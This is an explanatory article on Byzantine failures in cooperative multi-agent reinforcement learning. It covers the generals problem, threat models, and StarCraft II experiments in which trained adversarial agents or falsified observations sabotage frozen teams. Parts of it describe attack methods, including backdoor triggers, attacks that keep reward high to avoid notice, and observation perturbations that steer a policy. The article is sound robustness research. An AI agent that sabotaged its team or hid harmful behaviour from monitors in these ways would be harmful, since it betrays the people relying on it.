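# Byzantine failures in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

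## Cooperative learning teams and the origin of the Byzantine fault

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs (the agents) learn together and receive the same reward, so each does well only if the team does. Researchers mostly aim to use these methods in robot swarms and fleets of autonomous vehicles, and they usually test them on groups of units in the video game StarCraft II.

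A Byzantine failure occurs when a team member stops following its trained policy and acts arbitrarily while still appearing to function. In the worst case, its actions do as much harm as possible. The other members do not know whether any of them has failed, or which one. Broken hardware or a hostile takeover can cause the failure. Studies differ in their threat models, which specify what the faulty agent can control and know. The name comes from distributed computing, where researchers around 1980 worked out how many faulty machines a group of computers can contain and still reach agreement.

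### The learning team

The definitions are easier to follow in a small game in which two agents play 100 rounds. In each round, both choose A or B simultaneously, and the team scores 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. Each agent sees all of the other's past moves. Loyal agents carry out the policies they learned together, and two loyal agents can score 100 by matching in every round. This game is a simpler version of one that Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) used as a test in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. Their version has two states, one that rewards matching and one that rewards differing.

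The standard mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has seven parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the matching game |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The N members of the team | Two |
| States | Every situation the world can be in | The record of moves so far |
| Observations | What each agent perceives of the current state | The partner's latest move |
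| Actions | What each agent can choose; one choice per agent makes a joint action | A or B, so the joint actions are AA, AB, BA and BB |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action | The new pair of moves joins the record |
| Shared reward, R(s, a) | One number for the whole team, given state s and joint action a | 1 for AA or BB, otherwise 0 |
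| Discount factor, γ | A number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets the weight of later rewards | Unnecessary, since the game ends after 100 rounds |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. "Partially observable" means that an agent may see only a fraction of the state, as a soldier sees only the ground nearby. Transitions and reward both depend on the joint action, so one agent's choice can change the value of every other agent's choice.

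Because a single observation may reveal little, each agent keeps a history of what it has seen and done. Its policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each possible history, and the policies of all members together form the joint policy π. The return is the total reward with later rewards discounted, and the team's aim is to make its expected value as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

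Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over all randomness in the agents and the world. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. In a game of fixed length, one can omit γ and add up the rewards, which is how the matching game gets its score of 100.

A value function gives the expected return from a given point onward. V(s) is the expected return when the team starts in state s and follows its joint policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return when the team first takes joint action a in state s and then follows the policy. In the matching game, a state with two loyal agents and 60 rounds left has a value of 60. A mismatch in the next round has a Q-value of 59 if the agents match in every later round. Most learning algorithms estimate one of these functions from experience and use the estimate to improve the policies.

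### Training together and acting apart

The simplest way to train a team is to let each agent learn alone and treat its teammates as part of the environment. But the teammates are learning too, so the environment keeps changing and the convergence guarantee of single-agent Q-learning no longer holds. The whole team could instead be treated as a single agent, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million joint actions. The policy would also need every agent's observations at once, and agents in the field often cannot share them.

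Centralised training with decentralised execution avoids both problems. In *QMIX*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) describe training in a simulator or laboratory, where the learning algorithm has access to the global state and every agent's history. During execution, each agent acts only on its own history. Three widely used methods implement this in different ways.

QMIX gives each agent a neural network that estimates the value of each of its actions from that agent's own history. During training, a mixing network combines these estimates into one value for the team, using non-negative weights that depend on the global state. Raising one agent's estimate therefore never lowers the team's value, so if each agent picks the action with its highest estimate, together they choose the joint action with the highest estimated team value.

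MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) trains an actor network and a critic network for each agent. The actor uses the agent's own observations to choose a single action deterministically. The critic, used only during training, estimates the value of the joint action from all the agents' observations and actions. The learning algorithm uses these estimates to determine the direction in which to adjust the actor.

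MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) trains actors that output a probability for each action and a critic that estimates the value V(s) of the global state. Actions that turn out better than the critic predicted become more probable, and worse ones become less probable. The algorithm limits the gain from large policy changes in a single update, which keeps learning stable.

Because its weights are non-negative, QMIX cannot exactly represent some value functions, including the one for the last round of the matching game. The true team values there are 1 for AA and BB and 0 for AB and BA. If the first agent's estimate for A is at least as high as its estimate for B, switching that agent from B to A can never lower QMIX's estimate of the team's value, whatever the second agent does. QMIX must therefore assign AB a value at least as high as BB's, although the true values are 0 for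 AB and 1 for BB. If the first agent's estimate for B is higher, the same problem arises with BA and AA. Rashid and colleagues give the general rule that QMIX cannot exactly represent a value function in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time step. It can still approximate one, and an inexact value function may well yield a good policy. For example, two agents that learn to play A throughout score 100, however poor their estimates for the other joint actions.

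In their basic form, all three methods learn values for a team in which every agent follows the joint policy. It is in effect common knowledge among the agents that they will all do so, and nothing in training challenges that assumption. Designers of fault-tolerant computers stopped making the corresponding assumption about their processors about four decades ago.

### From faulty processors to traitorous generals

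In the 1970s, engineers at SRI International, a research institute in California, were working on SIFT, a NASA-sponsored computer designed to survive failures of its parts by running several processors at once. Such processors often have to agree on a common value, such as the time or the reading of a sensor that gives each of them a slightly different figure. If all the processors work, they can exchange their values and take an average. But a faulty processor can report different values to different neighbours, which then compute different averages.

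*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) defined the goal precisely as "interactive consistency". Every working processor must arrive at the same list of values, one for each processor, and the entry for a working processor must be the value it actually holds. The entry for a faulty processor may be anything, as long as it is the same on every working processor's list. The working processors do not have to identify the faulty ones. According to Lamport's note on the paper's history, people generally assumed before it appeared that three processors could tolerate one fault.

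Two years later, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced the story of the generals. Several divisions of an army are camped around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, such as whether to attack or retreat, but some of them may be traitors who want to keep the loyal ones from agreeing. Lamport chose to present the problem as a story because, as he writes in a note on the paper, the popularity of the dining philosophers, an older computing puzzle, had taught him that a story draws attention. He first made the generals Albanian, but changed them to Byzantine after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

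The problem reduces to a single general, the commander, sending an order to the others, his lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- Agreement: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- Obedience: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

If the generals take turns as commander, each using such a procedure to send his own opinion, all loyal generals end up with the same list of opinions. A majority vote over that list then gives them the same plan. A few traitors can swing the vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and in that case neither plan is clearly bad.

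The outcome depends on what a traitor can do to the messages. In the basic version, the generals send what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages. Every message arrives as it was sent, the receiver knows who sent it, and he notices if an expected message doesn't arrive. A traitor can't alter messages between two other generals, but he can put anything in his own, including false claims about what another general told him.

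### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

Suppose one of three people, a commander and two lieutenants, is a traitor. The commander sends each lieutenant an order, and the lieutenants then tell each other what they received. Three cases are enough to show the difficulty.

| Who is the traitor | What Lieutenant 1 hears | What Lieutenant 2 hears | What the conditions demand |
|---|---|---|---|
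| Lieutenant 2; the loyal commander orders an attack | Commander: "attack". Lieutenant 2: "he told me to retreat" | (traitor) | Lieutenant 1 must attack |
| Lieutenant 1; the loyal commander orders a retreat | (traitor) | Commander: "retreat". Lieutenant 1: "he told me to attack" | Lieutenant 2 must retreat |
| The commander, who sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2 | Commander: "attack". Lieutenant 2: "he told me to retreat" | Commander: "retreat". Lieutenant 1: "he told me to attack" | Both must do the same thing |

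When Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the obedience condition forces Lieutenant 1 to attack. When the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 hears the same words from the same people, so he cannot tell the two cases apart and must attack in both. Lieutenant 2 likewise cannot tell a traitorous commander from a loyal one whom Lieutenant 1 is lying about, so he must retreat. Under a traitorous commander, then, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, which violates the agreement condition.

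Exchanging more messages would not help the lieutenants. They could ask each other what they had told each other, but a traitor who lies consistently can keep the cases looking alike through every further exchange. Lamport and colleagues warn against trusting such an informal argument, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and refer the reader to the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof. There, Pease and colleagues construct the full set of messages for each case and show by induction that the cases stay indistinguishable however many rounds of messages the processors exchange, even infinitely many.

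The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some procedure allowed 3f generals to cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing f of the parts. A single traitor among the three would corrupt at most f parts, which the procedure can withstand, so the three would reach agreement. Since three generals cannot reach agreement when one is a traitor, no such procedure exists. With unsigned messages, a group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f traitors, or four members for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three.

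Requiring only approximate agreement does not lower the bound. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he ordered. If three generals could do this with a traitor among them, the commander could order 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who got a time close to either would act on it. One who got a time in between would ask the other lieutenant what he had decided and do the same, or retreat if the other was also undecided. The three generals would then have solved the exact problem, which is impossible with a traitor among them.

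### Four generals, and what signatures change

Adding a fourth general is enough to make one traitor harmless. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three reports he holds. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant receives the true order twice and at most one false report, so he follows the true order. If the commander is the traitor, he may send the lieutenants different orders, but they are all loyal and relay what they received honestly. Each therefore holds the same three reports, and they all make the same decision, which is to retreat if there is no majority.

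The general procedure applies this step recursively. Each lieutenant acts as commander when he relays the order, and the others then relay what he told them. Handling f traitors requires f + 1 rounds of messages. The number of messages for a single order grows quickly, from 9 for four generals with one possible traitor to 156 for seven generals with two.

Signatures prevent a traitor from misreporting what a loyal general told him. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his signed messages without detection, three generals can cope with one traitor. A traitorous lieutenant can't claim that a loyal commander said "retreat" when he said "attack", because he has no signed order to retreat. If the commander is the traitor and signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants discover the conflict when they compare them, and both reach the same decision by applying the same fixed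 rule to the pair. With enough rounds of relaying, this works for any number of traitors in a group of any size, although agreement is only meaningful when at least two generals are loyal.

Some sources, including Lamport's own note on the 1980 paper, also give a minimum of 2f + 1 members for signed messages. The theorems in the two papers set no such minimum. The figure probably reflects how a fault-tolerant computer uses the agreement. Once its processors agree on their inputs, they vote on the outputs, and the vote is reliable only if most of them are working. Lamport adds that the signatures in this setting need only withstand random faults, so they require far fewer resources than cryptographic ones.

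### When the faulty member acts

Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the Byzantine generals' problem guarantees only that all processors use the same meaningless value. They propose using several sensors for an important reading and several processors for each computation, followed by a vote. This duplication works because the processors all compute the same thing, so the system can discard any one answer without losing anything.

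A learning team mostly lacks that redundancy. Its members do different parts of one job, and in a Dec-POMDP the joint action directly affects the transitions and the reward, with no vote in between. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, argue that the standard defences, which filter out corrupted messages, are therefore insufficient for such teams, because screening cannot undo the damage done by an executed action. The matching game is an extreme case because it has no messages to sign and no third member to break a tie. Each agent's move is all its partner learns about it, and the two moves together decide the score.

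## Which failures count as Byzantine, and what threat models assume

When the partner in the matching game plays B although the trained policy calls for A, the other agent can't tell the cause from that move. A fault may have frozen the partner's output, an attacker may control it, or it may have trained with a different team that always played B. Whether the failure counts as Byzantine depends on what the other agent can safely assume about the partner from then on.

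A Byzantine teammate can take any available action, in any order. The rest of the team doesn't know which member it is and can assume nothing about it. It gives no warning because it still appears to function.

Li and colleagues express this with a hidden label, the agent's type θⁱ, which is 0 for a loyal agent and 1 for a Byzantine one. At each step, agent i chooses an action aⁱ from its trained policy, but the environment receives an action āⁱ that depends on the type:

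- If θⁱ = 0, then āⁱ = aⁱ.
- If θⁱ = 1, the attacker's policy π̂ⁱ supplies āⁱ.

This replacement is an action overwrite. The next state and the shared reward depend on the actions the environment receives. The attacker's policy may use everything agent i has seen and done. It can copy the loyal policy, choose actions at random, do nothing or cause as much harm as possible.

### Milder failures and unfamiliar partners

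Other kinds of failure come with an extra assumption that the team can use. The table shows the results of the matching game if the loyal agent plays A in all 100 rounds and a missing move counts as a mismatch.

| Partner | What the loyal agent may assume | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | It plays A throughout | 100 |
| Crashed before the start | It makes no moves | 0 |
| Random | It picks A or B with equal probability | 50 |
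| Slightly noisy | On average, at least four in five of its moves are A | 80 or more |
| Selfish | It maximises some reward of its own | Depends on that reward |
| Unfamiliar but well-meaning | It wants to match, but may have learned to play B | 0 if it plays B and neither adapts |
| Byzantine | Nothing | Anywhere from 0 to 100 |

A crashed agent can harm its team as much as a saboteur can, but its teammates can detect the crash because the agent stops acting. If the team knows that agents can fail only by crashing, it can trust any agent that is still acting. It can't do this when Byzantine failures are possible, because a Byzantine agent also keeps acting.

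A random partner is harder to spot, and Li and colleagues use one to represent hardware or software failure. It does limited damage because its actions don't depend on what the other agent does. In the matching game, every strategy averages 50 against it. A Byzantine partner can respond to an agent that always plays A by playing B every time.

Slightly noisy agents mostly follow their policies. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, model them by mixing a faulty policy π̂ into the trained policy π:

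επ̂ + (1 − ε)π

They set ε to 0.2 when the fault affects one agent and to 0.1 when it affects all of them. If π̂ always plays B, a partner with ε = 0.2 plays B in about 20 of 100 rounds, which gives the score of 80 in the table. Full Byzantine control of one agent corresponds to ε = 1, so tests with small values of ε provide little evidence about that case. Li, Mao and colleagues ran more than 82,000 experiments with simulated robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. They found that tuning a team for better cooperation also made it more robust to mild disturbances, but that the link weakened as the disturbances grew.

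Whether a selfish agent counts as Byzantine depends on what its teammates know about its goal. A robot that acts only to save its battery is predictable to teammates who know this, since it won't spend energy on sabotage. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) assumes that teammates don't know an agent's goal. In its model, an agent's type can take any value from 0 to 1. Type 0 maximises the team's reward, type 1 minimises it, and the types in between maximise some other reward that the team cannot see. A selfish agent with such a hidden reward is Byzantine to its teammates, although its behaviour may be far from the worst case.

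Research on ad hoc teamwork studies agents that must cooperate without having trained together. Li and colleagues distinguish these partners from Byzantine agents by their goals. Ad hoc partners share a common goal and have no conflicting secondary goals, while a Byzantine agent may aim to make the team fail. Their moves can still look the same. If an agent plays A, a stranger that learned to play B and a saboteur would both fail to match it in each of the first ten rounds. If the agent then switches to B, the stranger starts matching it, whereas the saboteur switches to A as soon as it detects the change. But a saboteur could also match for a while to pass for a stranger.

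### An agent that waits, falters or gets in the way

Suppose the last round of the matching game counts for 100 points instead of 1, so that a perfect team scores 199. A partner that plays A for 99 rounds and B in the last one cuts the score to 99. Its actions before the last round are identical to a loyal agent's, so observing them could not have exposed it.

The definition covers this agent, because the attacker's policy may copy the loyal one for any number of steps. It also covers a loyal agent that breaks down in the last round, since the others observe the same thing in both cases. Li and colleagues hold each agent's type fixed for an episode (one complete run of the task). Their model can still represent the late breakdown by treating the agent as Byzantine from the start and having the attacker's policy copy the loyal one until the fault occurs. An attacker could also plant such behaviour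 in advance. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes backdoor attacks, which hide a trigger in a learned model for the attacker to activate later.

An agent that fails only some of the time also fits the definition. Li and colleagues list intermittent attacks as an extension, though their formula already allows one fixed agent to alternate between loyal and harmful actions. It doesn't allow the fault to move from one agent to another. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents MARTA, a training method that does. At every state, a component called the Switcher either leaves the team alone or picks one agent to malfunction. Each malfunction is penalized or counts against a budget, so the Switcher learns to cause malfunctions in the states where they do the most harm.

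This choice of timing distinguishes an intermittent Byzantine fault from ordinary noise. In Traffic Junction, a test in which simulated cars cross a road network, Mguni and colleagues found that the Switcher concentrated its interventions at intersections and at entry and exit points. A car that ignores its policy for one step can cause a collision at an intersection but may do no harm on an open stretch of road.

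A car that stops in the crossing does nothing that looks wrong in isolation, since stopping a few metres earlier would be right and would let another car pass. The harm depends on where the car is and what the others are trying to do. Li and colleagues observed a related effect in StarCraft II, where a hijacked unit harmed its allies just by moving. In one battle it moved downwards and drew two allies away with it, leaving a single unit to face three opponents. In another it advanced as if to help, and two damaged allies pulled back, which exposed a weaker one to enemy fire.

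An agent is Byzantine if it has departed from its trained policy, regardless of how much harm it causes. A hijacked robot is therefore Byzantine even if it happens to stay out of everyone's way. If two robots follow their trained policies but get stuck in a corridor because their training never included corridors, the team is badly trained, but neither robot is Byzantine.

False sensor readings are harder to classify. An agent that receives them may run its trained policy correctly and still take the wrong action. The agent affects its teammates only through its actions, so Li and colleagues treat a falsified observation as another cause of a wrong action. In their experiments, a method trained against overwritten actions also withstood falsified observations, while a method designed for falsified observations failed against overwritten actions.

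Li, Mao and colleagues report an apparently opposite result, in which policies that were robust to action noise in all agents could fail when only one agent's observations were disturbed. The difference probably comes from how much of an agent's behavior each disturbance controls. Action noise with ε = 0.1 changes about a tenth of each agent's choices, whereas false observations can mislead one agent at every step. Training only with action noise therefore doesn't expose a team to a member that is wrong all the time.

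### Why filtering messages doesn't repair actions

Defences against corrupted messages work because the true message still exists elsewhere. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) relies on this to protect agents that learn together over a network. In its threat model, all agents are honest, but an attacker can alter or drop up to F transmissions per step. Each agent sends its current estimates to its neighbours, which forward what they receive, so copies of the same message reach an agent by several routes.

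Redundancy can let an agent recover the true content of a message. If the agent receives 2F + 1 copies and no two depend on the same transmission, at most F copies can be wrong, so at least F + 1 agree on the true content. Lee and Panagou's condition on the network is more involved but relies on the same kind of redundancy. They prove that, when the condition holds and the value and reward estimates are linear, the agents' learning converges with probability 1 to the same result as without an attack.

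The proof assumes that the agents are honest. Lee and Panagou note that with Byzantine agents, finding the exact optimal value functions is generally impossible, and that earlier methods guarantee only a result near the attack-free one. In their setting, no agent can see another's reward, so if an agent lies about its own, the others have no true value to check it against.

Byzantine agents can also cause harm through their actions, even if every message is true. In Sun and Wang's model, a central policy announces a joint action and every agent receives it correctly. The Byzantine agents then replace their own parts of it. If the plan is (a¹, a²) and the second agent is Byzantine, the environment receives (a¹, u), where u is any action the second agent can take. The team then accurately observes the resulting reward and new state, so a filter has no false information to remove.

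Voting, which lets a computer discard a faulty sensor's reading, has the same limit. Three robots can vote on what a fourth should do, but the vote changes nothing if the fourth ignores it. Voting would help only if the result controlled the fourth robot's motors through hardware it could not bypass, in which case the robot would no longer control its own actions. Once teammates notice a bad action, they can plan around the robot that took it and reduce later losses, but they cannot recover the lost round or undo a collision.

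### What a threat model has to specify

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early classification, sorts attacks on a single agent by what the attacker changes and what it knows about the policy. It also considers whether the attacker can compute the attack fast enough for real-time use and make the change physically. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attacker of teams by its knowledge, capability and objective. These categories need some more detail to describe Byzantine teammates.

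The attacker can interfere at several points in the loop between a team and its environment. It can overwrite an action, as above, or alter or drop a message. It can add a disturbance δᵢ to agent i's observation, usually limited so that no number in the observation changes by more than ε. It can falsify rewards, which matters while agents are still learning from them. It can also change the environment, for instance the mass of an object. A learning agent's teammate can have a similar effect without changing the physics, since its behaviour helps determine the learner's transitions and rewards. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies such attacks.

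The more Byzantine members a threat model allows, the more explanations the team must consider. In a team of ten with at most one Byzantine member, there are 11 possibilities, since it could be any one of the ten or nobody. With up to three, there are 176 (1 + 10 + 45 + 120). Li and colleagues assume at most one Byzantine member, who stays the same throughout an episode, as do Kazari and Dán. Sun and Wang allow a coalition of any size but keep its membership fixed over all episodes. They also cite Nika and colleagues (2024), who compute policies for games in which up to a set number of agents are corrupt.

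An attacker can exploit the weaknesses of finished policies during deployment, while an attacker with access during training can also influence what the policies become. Sun and Wang's agents face both kinds of attack at once, because they learn while the Byzantine members of their team are interfering.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the policies. The strongest have the network's design and all its learned parameters, which is often called white-box access. An attacker with less access may have records of observations and the actions that followed, which it can use to train an imitation of the policy and practise attacks on it. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies an attacker that sees only observations. It learns how the agents' observations normally relate to one another and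 then alters them so that they disagree, for example about which enemy is weakest. A second version cannot read the observations and knows only the number of agents, the size of an observation and the range of its values.

Seeing the current plan is a separate advantage. In the matching game, an agent that chooses its move by coin toss every round averages 50 against any partner that moves without seeing the toss, but a partner that sees it first can hold the score to 0.

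Budgets restrict the size or frequency of an attack, but their units differ. A budget may be an ε bound on sensor readings, F transmissions per step, or a number of malfunctions per episode, so a result obtained under one doesn't directly apply under another. Sun and Wang set no budget, so their Byzantine agents may overwrite every action they control.

Threat models usually assume that the attacker wants to minimize the team's return. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead considers an attacker that tries to increase safety violations, which the designers measure separately from reward, while keeping the reward high enough to avoid notice. A guaranteed minimum return does not protect against this attacker, because the return need not fall.

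Finally, a threat model must specify what the team can observe. Li and colleagues assume centralised training with decentralised execution, so each agent has only its own partial observations during deployment. Kazari and Dán's agents also observe the rewards as they arrive. Sun and Wang's learner observes planned actions, rewards and the full public state, but never the executed actions.

| Model | What the attacker changes | Who fails | When | What the attacker knows | Limit | Goal |
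|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Actions | One agent, fixed for the episode | Deployment, with the team's policies frozen | The agent's history, but not the current plan | None | Lowest team return |
| Li, Mao and colleagues | Actions, observations or environment | One agent or all | Deployment | From nothing to white-box access | Small ε for actions and observations | None (random faults) or lowest return |
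| Mguni and colleagues (MARTA) | Actions | At most one agent at a time, free to change at each step | Deployment, with practice faults in training | Joint behaviour, including proposed actions | Cost per malfunction or fixed budget | None (random faults) or lowest return |
| Andam and colleagues | Observations | All agents or a subset | Deployment | Observations only, or almost nothing | ε on each number | Loss of coordination |
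| Kazari and Dán | Actions | One agent, fixed for the episode | Deployment | The agent's history, but not the current plan | None | Unknown to the team |
| Sun and Wang | Actions | Unknown coalition, fixed for all episodes | While the team learns | Public history and current plan | None | Any, with the team judged by the worst case |
| Lee and Panagou | Messages | No agent; only transmissions fail | Training | No stated restriction | F transmissions per step | Any |
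| *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Observations | Limited subset of agents | Deployment | Global state and the agents' algorithms | Bounded change to each observation | More safety violations, with reward preserved |

### Realistic assumptions and convenient ones

Hidden identities and partial observations are realistic assumptions, because a robot in the field doesn't know which teammates have been hijacked and can't see the whole scene. Frozen policies are also realistic if the designers finish training before deployment, but they make the attacker's task easier. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can treat fixed policies as part of its environment and learn the most harmful response to them. In experiments, the attacker can practise for as many episodes as the researchers allow, which an outsider often couldn't do against a real team.

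Andam and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to have complete knowledge of deployed policies. This is a fair objection to using white-box experiments to predict typical attacks. A designer who wants a guarantee still has reason to assume full knowledge, because one leaked file could provide it. The attacker that Andam and colleagues study has limited knowledge but extensive access. Even the version that can't read observations can inject changes into them, and the paper doesn't specify how it gains that ability.

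The restriction to a single Byzantine agent is mostly a convenience. Li and colleagues describe attacks on several agents as a straightforward extension, and the notation only needs more of the labels θⁱ to equal 1. But the learning problem becomes harder, because there are more possible combinations of culprits and colluding agents can divide the sabotage between them. One faulty agent is a reasonable model of a worn-out motor but a poor model of a cyberattack on robots that run the same software and so share its vulnerabilities.

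Assuming that the faulty agent's identity is fixed suits a hijacked robot better than one with a loose cable, which may fail and recover several times in an hour. MARTA's switching faults are closer to the loose cable, except that a cable's failures aren't timed to do the most harm. Limiting observation changes to small amounts is plausible for sensor error but less so for deliberate deception, since a forged satellite position can be far from the true one.

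Sun and Wang say they use a central team policy to simplify the problem. Teams that train centrally but act separately have no such policy in deployment, and their members don't all see the full state. By contrast, the assumption that executed actions stay hidden makes the problem harder. Agents in the matching game see each other's moves and could recognise an overwrite at once. The assumption fits an energy network better, if its operator can read the state of the whole system but not what each device did.

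An attacker whose goal is the exact opposite of the team's is rare outside experiments. Broken hardware has no goal, and a thief who wants a warehouse robot to take one parcel to the wrong door would prefer everything else to run normally. Assuming a directly opposed attacker is appealing because a policy that secures a certain return against the most harmful attacker secures at least that much against any other attacker within the same limits. Kazari and Dán object that such a policy may do much worse against a milder attacker than a policy suited to that attacker. They add that training only approximates the worst-case policy, so a team that meets unfamiliar behaviour may not achieve even the theoretical minimum return.

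## What one bad teammate does to a trained team, and why

Researchers measure the damage a Byzantine agent does as the drop in the same trained team's cooperative return between when every agent is loyal and when an adversary controls one of them. In the matching game, an adversary that always plays B against an agent that always plays A does the maximum damage of 100.

The return can understate the harm. In the StarCraft II battles that many studies use, a team earns reward for damaging and killing enemy units as well as for winning, up to a total of 20. A team can lose every battle and still earn about 10, so researchers usually report the win rate too. Andam and colleagues also recommend measuring episode length, because an attacker with limited means is more likely to delay a team than to stop it, and delays use extra energy and computation.

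An attack can sometimes do harm while barely changing the team's return. The attack in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* caused more safety violations than earlier observation attacks did, while the task reward stayed close to normal.

### Training an attacker against a frozen team

The damage also depends on the attacker. A tester could script a few bad behaviours, such as standing still or acting at random, but these may miss a team's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to search for weaknesses in two-player contests between simulated robots. Later researchers applied the method to teams.

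The method works because the victim's policy is frozen. Normally, the probabilities of the next state, T(s, a_α, a_ν), depend on the current state s, the attacker's action a_α and the victim's action a_ν. If the victim's policy π_ν never changes, the attacker can treat the victim's responses as part of the environment:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s)

When the victim's policy is fixed, finding a harmful policy for the attacker is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's network, because it can learn from the victim's behaviour. Against a team, the policies of all the loyal agents become part of the environment, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the team's reward.

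Suppose the loyal agent in the matching game always plays A. An attacker receives −1 when it tries A and 0 when it tries B, so it soon settles on B. The same trial and error works on policies far too complicated for a person to analyse, and it can take relatively little training. Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the training that the victims had received.

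Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that a most harmful adversary exists for any team with fixed policies. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find it. If a trained attacker brings a team's return down to 40, a better attacker might bring it down to 10.

Surviving one attacker is weak evidence of safety. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against the adversary that had beaten it, the victim learned to cope with that adversary, but rerunning the attack produced a new adversary that could beat it. Attack methods also keep improving. The attack in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) outperformed an earlier type of attack by about 3% on video games and simulated control tasks, partly by coordinating each false observation with the ones before it.

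### One StarCraft unit against its own team

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) ran what they believed was the first study of attacks on cooperative teams. Their team of two Stalkers and three Zealots fought an equal force controlled by the game. They trained the team with QMIX, froze its policies and took over one Stalker. The table gives the results of 500 battles for each way of choosing that Stalker's actions.

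| How the Stalker chose its actions | Average return | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Its trained policy (no attack) | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest team value, according to QMIX | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest value, according to its own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| A policy trained to minimise the return | 9.39 | 0% |
| The same, with a penalty on actions that are hard to induce | 9.35 | 0% |

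The paper's abstract gives the normal win rate as 98.9% instead of 99.8%, but the collapse is plain either way.

Even the trained attackers may not have done the most harm possible. The attacker trained without the penalty had no goal except harming the team, so it should have done at least as much harm as the one trained with it, but it did slightly less. The difference is small enough to be chance, though it could also mean that training missed a more harmful policy.

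The Stalker that chose its lowest-valued actions walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed there, outliving its team. The trained attackers also hid at first. Once the team was nearly beaten, they moved towards the enemy and usually died as well. They occasionally lured teammates with them.

Lin and colleagues then did almost as much damage without controlling the Stalker directly. They used the trained attacker to pick a harmful action at each step, then altered the Stalker's observation until its own policy chose that action. The observation was 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes to them added up to 8.3 on average. The attack cut the return by 10.62, compared with 10.65 under direct control. A cruder way of altering the observations left the team winning 28.7% of its battles, far more than when the Stalker acted at random. A tester who tried only the cruder attack would have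 badly overestimated the team's robustness.

Guo, Chen and colleagues tested both QMIX and MAPPO in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using the same five-unit battle and another with 11 Marines on each side. In one test, they slightly falsified the agents' observations. In another, they replaced one unit with a traitor that had trained against its frozen teammates and saw only its own observations. The table shows the share of 32 battles that each team won.

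| Battle | Algorithm | No attack | False observations | Traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | QMIX | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | MAPPO | 100% | 65.6% | 0% |
| 11 Marines | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6.3% |
| 11 Marines | MAPPO | 100% | 31.3% | 0% |

Guo and colleagues write that false observations cut the win rates of both algorithms from 100% to below 15%. Their figures support this only for QMIX. MAPPO withstood false observations much better, but did no better than QMIX against a traitor. The samples are small (a 6.3% win rate is just two wins), but the drop from winning almost every game to losing almost every game is too large to be chance.

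### Sabotage or a missing ally

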